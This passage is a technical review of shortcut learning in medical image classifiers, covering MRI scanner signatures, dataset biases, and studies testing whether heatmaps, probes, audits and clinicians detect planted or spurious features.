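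Whichever reading is right, the 2025 study exposes a dependence without correcting it in any of its eight versions, and it trains no network to ignore the outline. Tinauer and colleagues propose two remedies, quantitative scans such as R2* maps and a penalty like the one used in 2022. The group's experiment on R2* maps offers limited support for either. Skull-stripping raised accuracy by nearly 13 points in that experiment, and the heatmaps still suggested that the network trained on stripped scans was using the mask and the brain's volume. The penalised network trained on whole-head scans, so it had no artificial edge to learn from, but the experiment did not test whether its predictions depended any less on brain size.

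## Scanner and site differences in MRI

The Graz group could not rule out that its Alzheimer's networks had learned differences between the scanners in ADNI. Two MRI machines rarely produce the same image of the same brain. A stronger magnet reduces noise and changes the contrast between tissues. The protocol, meaning the timings, angles and voxel size that a hospital programs into the machine, also changes the contrast, and each manufacturer uses its own proprietary method to turn the raw signal into an image. The brightness scale is also arbitrary, because the values in an ordinary MRI scan have no physical unit. Together these effects form a scanner signature, a pattern in the image that a network can use to identify the machine or site that produced it.

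*Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* (Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues, 2023) compared scans from the three main makers, GE, Philips and Siemens. The scans came from ADNI1 (1,638) and ADNI2 (865), two phases of the Alzheimer's project, as well as PPMI (528), a Parkinson's study, and CALSNIC2 (545), a Canadian study of the motor neurone disease ALS. In ADNI1 the average contrast-to-noise ratio was 50 on Philips machines and about 20 on the other two makes. In ADNI2 Philips had the lowest ratio, 12, compared with 18 for GE and 34 for Siemens. A scanner's signature depends on its model and protocol as well as its maker, so a program could not subtract one fixed signature from all Philips scans.

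Standard preprocessing does not remove the scanner's signature. Kushol and colleagues stripped the skull, corrected gradual brightness changes across the image, aligned every brain to a template and normalised the intensities. Three different networks still identified the manufacturer for more than 98 percent of scans in ADNI1, ADNI2 and CALSNIC2, and for 93 to 96 percent in PPMI. A large network isn't necessary. *"Real-world" radiomics from multi-vendor MRI* reports that naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers, predicted manufacturer, scanner model and field strength from summary features of breast MRI images, with an AUC above 0.9 for each.

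### How the signature becomes a shortcut

The scanner signature becomes a spurious feature only when the proportion of patients to healthy people differs between machines, which often happens when researchers combine collections. The Parkinson's data in the manufacturer study had this problem. PPMI had 123 scans of patients from GE machines but only 34 of healthy people, and the Philips scans had a similar imbalance. Kushol and colleagues added healthy scans from ADNI2 to even out the numbers, though the Siemens group needed few of them.

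The best network then reached 88 percent accuracy on the GE scans and 82 percent on the Philips scans, but only 72 percent on the Siemens scans. Kushol and colleagues suggest that the borrowed scans may explain the difference. If so, the networks were partly distinguishing between two studies. They may also have been distinguishing people by age, because ADNI2's healthy volunteers were 74 to 76 years old on average and PPMI's patients were 62 or 63. Kushol and colleagues did not test either possibility.

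A popular collection of brain tumour images has the same flaw built in. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026) describes its current version, which has 7,200 slices in four classes: three types of tumour and no tumour. The images without a tumour come from one source collection and the gliomas from another. A network can therefore use any difference in how the two sources acquired or saved their images to separate glioma from healthy, and score well on the collection's own test images.

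Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, found a shortcut that they propose came from how radiologists selected the images rather than from the scanners. The dataset consists of single 2D slices, and the choice of slice can reveal the tumour type. For instance, a slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour would pass through the base of the brain, so the surrounding anatomy would indicate the type. In several experiments, Wallis and Buvat withheld all information about the tumour itself and still classified tumours with high accuracy. They add that no other paper using the dataset mentions the bias.

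A tumour's location is a legitimate clue to its type. But a model that relies on which slice was chosen depends on someone having already found the tumour, much as a model that identifies collapsed lungs by their chest drains depends on someone having already treated them.

The evidence for this bias is the network's accuracy without the tumour, which can be measured without an explanation method. A heatmap would have been hard to interpret here, because relevance on the normal tissue around a tumour could mean that the network was using either the position of the slice or the swelling and displacement that tumours cause.

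### Testing on a scanner the network has not seen

Kushol and colleagues trained networks on scans from one manufacturer's machines and tested them on scans from the other two manufacturers' machines. The table gives results for ADDFormer, the most accurate network overall, which classifies 15 slices of each brain and takes a majority vote. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy on new people scanned on the same manufacturer's machines, and the second is the accuracy on scans from the other two manufacturers' machines.

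| Patients compared with healthy people | Trained on GE | Trained on Philips | Trained on Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI1 | 86% → 86% | 85% → 71% | 88% → 79% |
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI2 | 89% → 80% | 91% → 75% | 86% → 83% |
| Mild cognitive impairment, ADNI1 | 75% → 71% | 71% → 64% | 71% → 66% |
| Parkinson's disease, PPMI | 88% → 63% | 82% → 67% | 72% → 60% |
| ALS, CALSNIC2 | 82% → 61% | 79% → 62% | 78% → 68% |

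Accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons, often by ten points or more. It did not fall for the network trained on GE scans in ADNI1. Some of the other figures are unreliable. CALSNIC2 had only 49 GE scans, so a test on 15 percent of them uses seven or eight. In both phases of ADNI, the Philips scans included many more healthy people than Alzheimer's patients, while the Siemens scans were evenly split. This difference could account for part of the loss in accuracy.

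*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as evidence that diagnostic models exploit the scanner's manufacturer. The experiment doesn't quite support that, because each network was trained on scans from only one manufacturer, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the diagnosis. The losses in performance show that the networks are fragile, but a shortcut is only one possible cause. A network that uses only the hippocampus can still fail on another machine if the hippocampus looks different there. If the networks did learn a shortcut, it might have been the scanner model or site, which could have correlated with the diagnosis within one manufacturer's scans.

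A network can also stay accurate on a new scanner while relying on a spurious feature. Suppose the training hospital sends its sickest patients to an older machine with noisier images. If the second hospital does the same, a network that relies on noise will do well at both. Testing on a new scanner is most informative when researchers know how each site divided patients and healthy people among its machines.

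Kushol and colleagues also tried to remove the signature with ComBat, a statistical method that estimates how each scanner shifts and scales the measurements and then reverses those changes. ComBat has worked well on small sets of measurements, such as cortical thickness in different regions, but here they applied it to every voxel. Accuracy on the other makers' scans rose in only 13 of 60 comparisons, and for the ADDFormer network trained on Siemens scans in ADNI2 it fell from 83 to 69 percent. The corrected images had lost small details in the cortex. The team identified the problem without explanation methods, by predicting the manufacturer, plotting measures of image quality and testing across makers.

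### Predicting the scanner or site

If a network can identify the scanner from an image, a classifier could use scanner differences as a shortcut. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* tested this on 1,880 scans from 41 sites, originally collected for classifying Parkinson's disease. The networks identified the correct site for 85 percent of scans, compared with about 2 percent expected from guessing among 41 equally large sites. Harmonising the intensities did not change this accuracy.

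The study also trained a network on deformation maps, which record how much each part of a brain has to stretch or shrink to fit a template and contain no brightness values. This network still identified the site 54 percent of the time, so brain shape can also reveal the site. *An unexpected confounder* (Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika, 2024) also found that networks use brain shape to tell databases apart. Scanner distortion may cause some of these differences in shape, but sites also recruit different people, and age and disease change the shape of the brain.

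In the Parkinson's scans, disease status and scanner type were both significant confounders of the site predictions. Site and diagnosis were therefore associated, so a Parkinson's classifier trained on these scans could have benefited from learning to recognise the site. The most direct way to check whether a classifier relies mostly on site is to compute its AUC separately within each site, as Zech and colleagues did for pneumonia. If it does, the AUC will drop towards 0.5.

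A stricter version of the prediction test uses the diagnostic model's activations. Researchers freeze the trained network and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the scanner from the activations of one of the network's last layers. If the probe succeeds, that layer still contains information about the scanner, though the model may not use it in the final step of the diagnosis.

Achara and colleagues ran this test with sex in place of the scanner. They trained one network to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays where nearly all the patients with fluid were women and nearly all those without it were men, and a second network on balanced data. The first network relied heavily on the shortcut and, on a balanced test set, classified only 26 percent of its worst group correctly. The second did far better. Yet a probe could predict sex from both networks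 almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.92 for the first and 0.91 for the second. With brain scans, the AUCs were 0.79 and 0.76.

This is strong evidence that finding information in a network is a poor guide to whether the network uses it. Erasing the information and checking whether the diagnosis changes can also mislead. Achara and colleagues removed the direction in the activations that the probe had used to predict sex, and the networks' predictions barely changed, even when the training data were skewed. They conclude that the networks used sex in a more distributed form than a single direction can capture.

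### Classifying without the diseased region

Another test removes the part of the image that should matter and checks whether classification still works. For a scanner shortcut, the natural region to keep is the air around the head, which contains noise and reconstruction traces but no anatomy. When the target is a tumour, the natural region to keep is the rest of the brain. The two ways to run this test measure different things.

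If a new network trained on the background alone succeeds, the background predicts the label in that dataset. A network trained on whole images still may not use the background, because the tumour may be easier to learn. If a network already trained on whole images succeeds when shown only the background, that network can classify images without seeing the tumour. *Mask of truth* (2025) ran this second test on medical images other than MRI. Models trained on full images still performed well with the region of interest removed, and better than on images of that region alone.

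Neither version of the masking test is conclusive. Disease often affects tissue outside the outlined region, and the mask's shape can reveal the size and position of what it covers. Masked images are also unlike the training images, so a poor result may only reflect the unfamiliar input. Using background air instead of a disease region mostly avoids the first two problems, so air is better for testing scanner effects. But skull-stripping also removes the air, and any remaining scanner signature is inside the brain, where no mask can separate it from the anatomy.

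### Why a heatmap can miss a scanner signature

A heatmap shows which regions of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features of those regions mattered. If a heatmap highlights the hippocampus, the network may have used shrinkage, or it may have used the sharpness of the hippocampal border, which differs between scanners. The heatmap would look the same in both cases, so a doctor would approve of it even if the network had relied on the scanner difference.

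Methods such as LRP, which divide the output score among the voxels, can hide a scanner signature that is spread over the whole image. A brain at a resolution of one millimetre fills roughly 1.5 million voxels, and the two hippocampi about 7,000. Suppose the scanner's noise pattern adds 2 points to the score for Alzheimer's disease, evenly across the brain, and the shrunken hippocampi add 1 point. Each hippocampal voxel then receives about 0.00014 points from the shrinkage, and each voxel of the brain receives about 0.0000013 from the noise. The hippocampi would appear about a hundred times brighter than the rest of the brain, and the noise would be invisible on a normal colour scale, although it contributed twice as much to the score.

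In this example, adding up the relevance by region would show that most of the score came from outside the hippocampus. It wouldn't show whether that relevance came from the scanner or from atrophy elsewhere in the brain.

### OSCAR: comparing heatmaps across a dataset

OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues introduced in December 2025, statistically compares heatmaps from three networks instead of relying on inspection of single heatmaps. The test network is the diagnostic model being tested. The attribute network learns to predict the suspected shortcut, such as sex or scanner. The balanced network learns the diagnosis from data in which the shortcut and the diagnosis are approximately unrelated. If the test network uses the shortcut, its heatmaps should resemble the attribute network's more than can be explained by what both share with the balanced network's.

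The program computes a heatmap from each network for every test image, divides the image into regions, and ranks the regions by their average relevance. Each region's median rank over all the images then goes into a profile of the network, which shows which regions usually matter most. Because the profile uses only ranks, it doesn't change if one network's heatmaps are brighter overall.

The main result is a partial correlation. Let r(T,A) be the correlation between the profiles of the test and attribute networks, and let r(T,B) and r(A,B) be their correlations with the balanced network's profile. Then

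partial correlation = [r(T,A) − r(T,B) × r(A,B)] / √[(1 − r(T,B)²)(1 − r(A,B)²)].

If the test profile's correlation with the balanced profile, r(T,B), is 0.5 and the attribute profile's, r(A,B), is 0.4, the test and attribute profiles would correlate at 0.2 just because both resemble the balanced profile. An observed r(T,A) of 0.2 therefore gives a partial correlation of zero, while 0.8 gives 0.76. OSCAR also calculates how much each region contributes to the partial correlation, which produces a map of where the shortcut seems to lie.

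For brain MRI, Achara and colleagues used ADNI scans and made sex the shortcut. The test network was trained on 859 scans of healthy women and 459 of men with Alzheimer's disease, but only 21 of healthy men and 8 of women with the disease. Over the 95 regions of a brain atlas, the partial correlation was 0.89. For chest X-rays, it was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the choice of regions. When they added more counterexamples to the X-ray training data, worst group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell towards zero. This is the best evidence for the method because the score followed a change in reliance that the researchers measured without heatmaps. The probe's AUC hardly changed over the same range for one of the two X-ray networks.

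The team then used the maps to correct the networks without retraining, by turning down activations in regions linked to the shortcut and turning up those in regions linked to the task. On photographs of faces, where the task was to classify hair colour and the shortcut was gender, one network's worst-group accuracy rose from 21 to 75 percent. With shuffled maps it stayed at 21 percent on average, so the improvement depended on the location information in the maps. The results were much weaker on chest X-rays, where one network's worst-group accuracy rose from 26 to 30 percent and the other's fell from 35 to 33 percent. Achara and colleagues did not try the correction on MRI.

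OSCAR has not been tested on scanner differences, which would probably be harder for it to handle than sex. The method requires a named attribute and a record of it for the training images. The balanced network must be trained on both patients and healthy people from each machine, which is impossible if a study scanned all its patients on one machine and all its controls on another. The images must also line up, so that a region means the same thing in every scan. OSCAR ranks regions, and a scanner signature that affects all regions equally would give none a higher rank than another, so the attribute network's profile could consist largely of noise. Achara and colleagues found that the partial correlation still worked when sex cues seemed to be spread across the chest, but those cues probably had some spatial pattern, such as the shadow of breast tissue.

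### The August 2026 successor

A single profile per dataset can hide shortcuts that affect only some of the images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compute the partial correlations separately for each image. Each image gets one map of regions linked to the shortcut and another of regions linked to the task. The program then sorts these maps into eight recurring patterns, called shortcut groups. An auditor can look at typical images and error rates for each group. In tests on new images, the 20% with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the errors.

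The study has no MRI data, but two of its five datasets have shortcuts that resemble a scanner signature. In the dataset for finding tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes, 14,500 of the 15,000 tumour images in training came from one group of medical centres. In the dataset for recognising melanoma, most of the melanomas came from one of two source collections. The researchers measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the four combinations of label and shortcut.

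In the two types of network, masking the regions that the maps linked most strongly to the shortcut narrowed this gap by 6 and 7 points on chest X-rays, where the shortcut was sex, but widened it by 10 and 8 points on the microscope images. Weakening the signals from the same regions inside the network was also unreliable for the microscope and skin images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues suggest that staining, colour calibration, resolution and texture are hard to suppress by location because they are spread over the image. A scanner signature poses the same difficulty, and their results are the closest available evidence of how these methods would handle one.

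Turning up the task regions at the same time worked better, narrowing the gap on the microscope images by 3 to 4 points. In a transformer, one of the two network types, repeating the correction five times narrowed a 32-point gap by 7 points. But the method needs a balanced network of the same type to compute the maps, and the balanced transformer had a gap of only 11 points, so anyone able to apply the correction has already trained a better model. The maps may still help explain what went wrong with the first model, although the researchers caution that the maps do not identify causes. A region can also count towards the shortcut because both networks gave it less weight than expected.

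### Auditing the dataset instead of the model

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that looks for potential shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. G-AUDIT plots the attributes recorded with each image, such as the patient's sex or the year of collection, on two axes, utility and detectability. The Jerusalem Post reported on the method in August 2026 in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*.

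*Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version for medical images, defines utility as the amount of information that knowing the attribute gives about the label. The standard formula for this is

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, measured in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose a study has equal numbers of patients and healthy people, with 90 percent of the patients on one scanner and 90 percent of the healthy people on another. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the scanner's utility is 0.53 bits. If both groups had used the two scanners equally, it would be zero. Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute is dangerous when both are high, because a network can then see it and gains by using it.

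*Data AUDIT* checked the approach against hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably picked out artefacts nearly imperceptible to people. According to The Jerusalem Post, G-AUDIT ranked image height, image width and year of collection as the riskiest attributes in one set of images. Image size often indicates the source. Most programs resize every image before training, but this may not hide the source. In the skin data that Achara, Manickam and colleagues used, one collection's images measured 600 by 450 pixels and the other's 1,024 by 1,024. Networks could still identify the source 99 percent of the time after all the images had been resized to the same square.

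For MRI, the audit's test of detectability is almost redundant because the manufacturer is so easy to detect. The risk depends mainly on the manufacturer's utility, which researchers can calculate from a spreadsheet of diagnoses and scanners without opening an image. This calculation would have flagged the borrowed healthy scans in the Parkinson's experiment, provided the spreadsheet recorded which study each scan came from. It would probably not have flagged the choice of slices that Wallis and Buvat discovered, because datasets seldom record why a radiologist picked a slice. It also gives the same result for every model trained on the data, including one that ignores the scanner.

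## Planted shortcuts: whether explanation methods and people find them

Nobody knows exactly how much a real MRI classifier relies on the scanner, so it is hard to judge whether an explanation of that classifier is right. Some researchers therefore plant a shortcut themselves by adding a tag or pattern to the training images of one class. After confirming that the trained network relies on it, they test whether explanation methods, or people using them, can find it.

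### A tag, stripes and a blurred background in X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues begin with an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. Their experiments test whether explanations would reveal the problem.

They trained networks on 12,282 hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, 5,778 knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and images of ten breeds of dog. For each task, they planted one of three features in a single class: a tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. That class was pre-puberty for the hand X-rays and grade 2 for the knee X-rays. They call the blur non-visible because a person would be unlikely to notice it.

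They then compared spurious networks, which relied almost entirely on the tag (spurious score above 0.85), with normal networks, which hardly relied on it (score below 0.1). A network that relied partly on the tag and partly on the bones would probably be harder to diagnose.

The team used three measures to evaluate explanation methods, each scoring how similar two heatmaps are. Known-feature detection compares a spurious network's heatmap for an image containing the feature with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the feature. A high score is good. The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious network's heatmaps with a normal network's on images without the feature. A high score is bad because an engineer who had only such images would see nothing unusual. The false alarm measure makes the same comparison on images with the feature. A high score is bad here too, because the heatmap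 would lead an engineer to suspect a network that ignores the feature.

For heatmaps, all three measures use the structural similarity index, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Adebayo and colleagues call 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high.

They tested four kinds of heatmap. The plain gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel changes the class score. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image brightens from black to its normal appearance, then multiplies each pixel's total by how far the pixel is from black. Guided backpropagation drops negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

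| Measure | Tag: first three methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: first three methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-feature detection (high is good) | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern (high is bad) | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it, and guided backpropagation did so most clearly. None of them highlighted the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there and measured the heatmaps against it.

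The heatmaps also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. For tagged hand X-rays, the similarity between the normal networks' heatmaps and the ideal tag-only heatmap was 0.46 to 0.61, not far below the 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag-only heatmap slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for those that relied on the tag (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not tell whether the network relied on it.

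Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps of untagged images give no warning that a network relies on the tag, but their figures support this less clearly. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 on untagged images. That is weak similarity on the team's own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. Two normal networks trained from different starting points might differ just as much, and only comparing such networks could show whether the tag caused the difference. The conclusion is still sensible in practice, because the engineer has no normal network to compare with.

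Concept scores produced fewer false alarms. The researchers tested the planted features alongside six concepts that radiologists use to judge bone age (three sets of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist). The scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur, and they did not falsely indicate reliance in the normal networks. A statistical test on the six clinical concepts alone could not distinguish spurious networks from normal ones.

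One variant, ACE, doesn't require the user to think of the tag, because it cuts images into segments and treats each as a possible concept. In the team's trial, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. If the network relies on the tag, the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray should also have tags, and they generally did. The engineer still has to choose a tagged X-ray and notice what the top images have in common. A standard quality check for these rankings measures the share of top images that belong to the correct class. This share rose in spurious networks, so the check can make them look more trustworthy.

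### Two hundred people and a dog-breed classifier

Similarity scores may not reflect what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers randomly split them into two groups and warned one, but not the other, about possible spurious features. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

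| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the spurious network. Without a warning, participants shown heatmaps or concept scores gave a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those shown predictions alone. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues found that no method led unwarned participants to reject the network conclusively. Heatmaps did no better with the warning, which is surprising because they mark a tag brightly.

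It is unclear how far this applies to medicine, because nobody judged a medical image. Most people know roughly how a beagle differs from a pug and can see that a tag is irrelevant to the breed. Deciding whether a highlighted patch of a hand X-ray matters takes training, so lay people would probably do worse with X-rays, while radiologists might do better.

People may also see evidence that a classifier relies on a shortcut and not regard that as a fault. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants received concept-based explanations, some of which suggested that the classifier had used the background of the scene, but they did not seem to care whether it had.

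### Why heatmaps raise false alarms

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues offer an explanation for the false alarms. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs, some with a translucent watermark. In the first training set, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats carried the watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark didn't help distinguish them. The third had no watermarks.

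The networks trained on the first set used the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 when the watermark was also associated with dogs in the test images, and 0.79 when it was equally common in both classes. The networks trained on the second set had an AUC of about 0.89 on every test set, with or without the watermark.

The team then made heatmaps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, and divided the average relevance inside the watermark area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 for all three kinds of network when the test image carried the watermark, and around 1 when it didn't. Across the five methods, the presence of the watermark in the test image accounted for 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, while which of the two training sets the network had learned from accounted for only 2 to 3 percent. An edge-detection filter,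 which doesn't use a network, produced much the same pattern.

Clark and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps mostly reflect how much a mark stands out in the image. The networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it even more relevance than the others did, which supports this conclusion. A network trained on watermarked images could learn to use a watermark unrelated to the class, because locating it helps the network make out the animal underneath. The heatmap would then highlight pixels the network really uses, though not as a shortcut. The networks trained without watermarks had no chance to learn this. However, their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images carried the watermark, so perhaps not all of the relevance they gave it was misplaced.

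The formula for Integrated Gradients suggests one way this could happen. The method multiplies the network's sensitivity to a pixel by the pixel's distance from black. If the network is equally sensitive to a white pixel and a dark grey one, the white pixel gets more relevance, and a black pixel gets none. To test the role of brightness, Clark and colleagues reversed the numerical coding so that dark pixels had high values, then retrained the networks. The images looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. With three of the methods, including Integrated Gradients, the watermark no longer stood out, and in most cases it received less relevance than the same area without it. The other two, deconvolution and a version of LRP called LRP-αβ, still highlighted it, as an edge detector would. The Graz group's rule belongs to the αβ family, which is another reason not to treat a bright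 outline around a skull-stripped brain as proof of reliance.

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles, so the shortcut was spread across the image, as a scanner signature is. Networks trained with darker animals and brighter vehicles relied heavily on brightness, and their AUC dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness was no longer linked to the class. With four of the five methods, however, the relevance assigned to brightness depended on how bright the test image was and hardly at all on what the network had learned. With the fifth, deconvolution, the relevance differed between brightened and darkened photographs only in the networks that had learned the shortcut.

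This account fits the false alarms in the X-ray experiments well, since a hospital tag is bright and has sharp edges, but it doesn't fully explain them. Integrated Gradients is the only method that appears in both studies, and the plain gradient also raised false alarms even though it does not multiply by brightness. Clark and colleagues used one standard type of network and ignored whether relevance was positive or negative, so a heatmap that kept the sign might separate the networks better.

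### A machine that reads the explanations

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) is a direct reply to Adebayo and colleagues. It argues that their measures are hard to interpret and cannot compare different types of explanation, because they use a similarity score for heatmaps and a statistical test for concept scores.

To demonstrate the problem, they applied the measures to made-up explanations of networks that classify simple shapes. An ideal heatmap, which highlighted only a planted stripe for spurious networks and only the shape for normal ones, scored 1.000 for known-feature detection, while a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965. The ideal heatmap scored 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure and the noise scored 0.996. A measure that can barely distinguish a perfect heatmap from noise cannot rank real methods. But Adebayo and colleagues report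 that two random images have a similarity close to zero, so the two teams probably calculated or scaled the index differently. The criticism may therefore apply less to the original X-ray figures than it seems to.

Their alternative replaces the human user with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. For each planted feature, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks, using 70 of each to train the second classifier and 30 of each to test it. The score is the second classifier's accuracy on the test networks, where 0.5 is chance. The images were computer-generated shapes from two public datasets, dSprites (2D) and 3dshapes (3D). The planted features were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image.

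| Explanation | Flat shapes: square / stripe / noise | 3D shapes: square / stripe / noise |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.80 / 0.83 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.87 / 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.72 / 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5, so each type of explanation contained some information about whether the network was spurious. With the 3D shapes, the second classifier was almost always right, even when the heatmap came from an image that lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class unrelated to that feature. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in those heatmaps that a person could use, and conclude that explanations contain a great deal of information about shortcuts, often in a form that people cannot perceive.

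Their subtitle says that some explanations "may be effective", but this result contradicts Adebayo and colleagues less than that suggests. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a user who doesn't know the feature can find it. The second classifier has had 70 examples of networks that rely on that feature, so the feature is effectively known. It also classifies a network without identifying the shortcut. Planting a feature in one class may change how a network processes every class, and the classifier may be detecting that general change. A more relevant test would be to train it on networks that rely on squares and stripes, then try it on networks that rely on noise.

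The noise results are still relevant to MRI, because a scanner signature is more like noise over the whole image than like a tag. They suggest that reliance on a diffuse feature can leave a detectable trace in heatmaps. To use that trace, a hospital would need dozens of comparable networks already known to rely on the scanner.

### Confounders in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion with medical images. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. They altered X-rays of patients with the condition by adding a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area that hid part of the lower image, all of which imitate real artefacts. They varied the share of these patients' X-rays with the artefact from 0 to 100 percent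 and left X-rays of people without the condition unchanged.

The test images had the same share of artefacts as the training images. As this share rose, the networks' AUC rose too, and it was almost perfect when the share reached 100 percent.

The first of their two measures, confounder sensitivity, is the proportion of the artefact's pixels that fall in the top 10 percent of the heatmap's pixels. Highlighting pixels at random would score about 0.1. The second measure compares the explanations of the same image with and without the artefact, which should differ if the artefact changed the prediction. Both measures use only images whose predicted class changes when the researchers add the artefact.

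Sun and colleagues tested five explanation methods on a standard network: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, a counterfactual method called Gifsplanation, LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP estimate how much each patch of an image contributes to the prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near that image. The sixth method, Attri-Net, is itself a classifier. It generates a map of disease features for each image and makes its diagnosis from the map alone, so the map is part of the calculation rather than an interpretation added later.

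SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both measures. SHAP was very good at finding the tag, which is small enough to fit inside one of its patches, but had difficulty finding the thin vertical lines. Attri-Net was the only method that highlighted the lines in a way people could interpret, and it gave the most balanced results overall. But it cannot be used to audit a hospital's existing network, because Attri-Net's maps explain only its own decisions. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation gave similar sensitivity scores whether or not the training images contained the artefact.

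That last result agrees with Adebayo and colleagues, who found guided backpropagation best at highlighting a known tag and also among the most prone to false alarms. The two studies reach different verdicts mainly because they tested different things. Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or Attri-Net. Sun and colleagues planted only visible artefacts, nothing like the blurred background, and they scored each explanation against the artefact's known location, without asking people to work out from a heatmap what was wrong. They describe the spurious correlation as unknown, but their measures correspond to detecting a known feature.

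The test is also easier because it uses only images whose diagnosis flips when the artefact is added. The artefact has a large effect on these images, so a method that tracks the prediction has a good chance of finding it. This selection also complicates the check for false alarms. Sun and colleagues expect a sensitivity of zero for networks trained without artefacts, but they score those networks only on images where the artefact flips the diagnosis, and an accurate heatmap should highlight it there.

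### Known and unknown shortcuts

These experiments suggest that explanations can confirm reliance on a visible feature that someone already suspects. The auditor has to use images that contain the feature, ask about the class that goes with it, and choose a method that doesn't highlight every bright mark. Explanations are most dependable for known, visible features such as a tag, but an auditor needs them least there because the spurious score measures reliance directly. The spurious score also works for a known feature that is hard to see, like the blur, where heatmaps and concept scores both failed.

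Heatmaps are more promising for finding visible features that nobody suspects than the cause-for-concern results imply. The cause-for-concern measure assumes that the auditor has only images without the feature, but a hospital's test images usually contain the same tags as its training images, so someone who looks through enough heatmaps will probably come across a highlighted tag. Because heatmaps also produce false alarms, a highlighted tag is only a reason to run the direct test. Nothing in these studies gave people a way to discover a feature that is both unknown and hard to see, such as a scanner signature that nobody has thought to test for.

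### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

In the planted-shortcut experiments, the user is an engineer with time to study a network, whereas a doctor at the bedside sees one patient's heatmap at a time. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the doctor's situation in a randomised survey published in JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

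Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. The Hospitalist reports that two cases came without AI, six with a model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI cases were systematically biased, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

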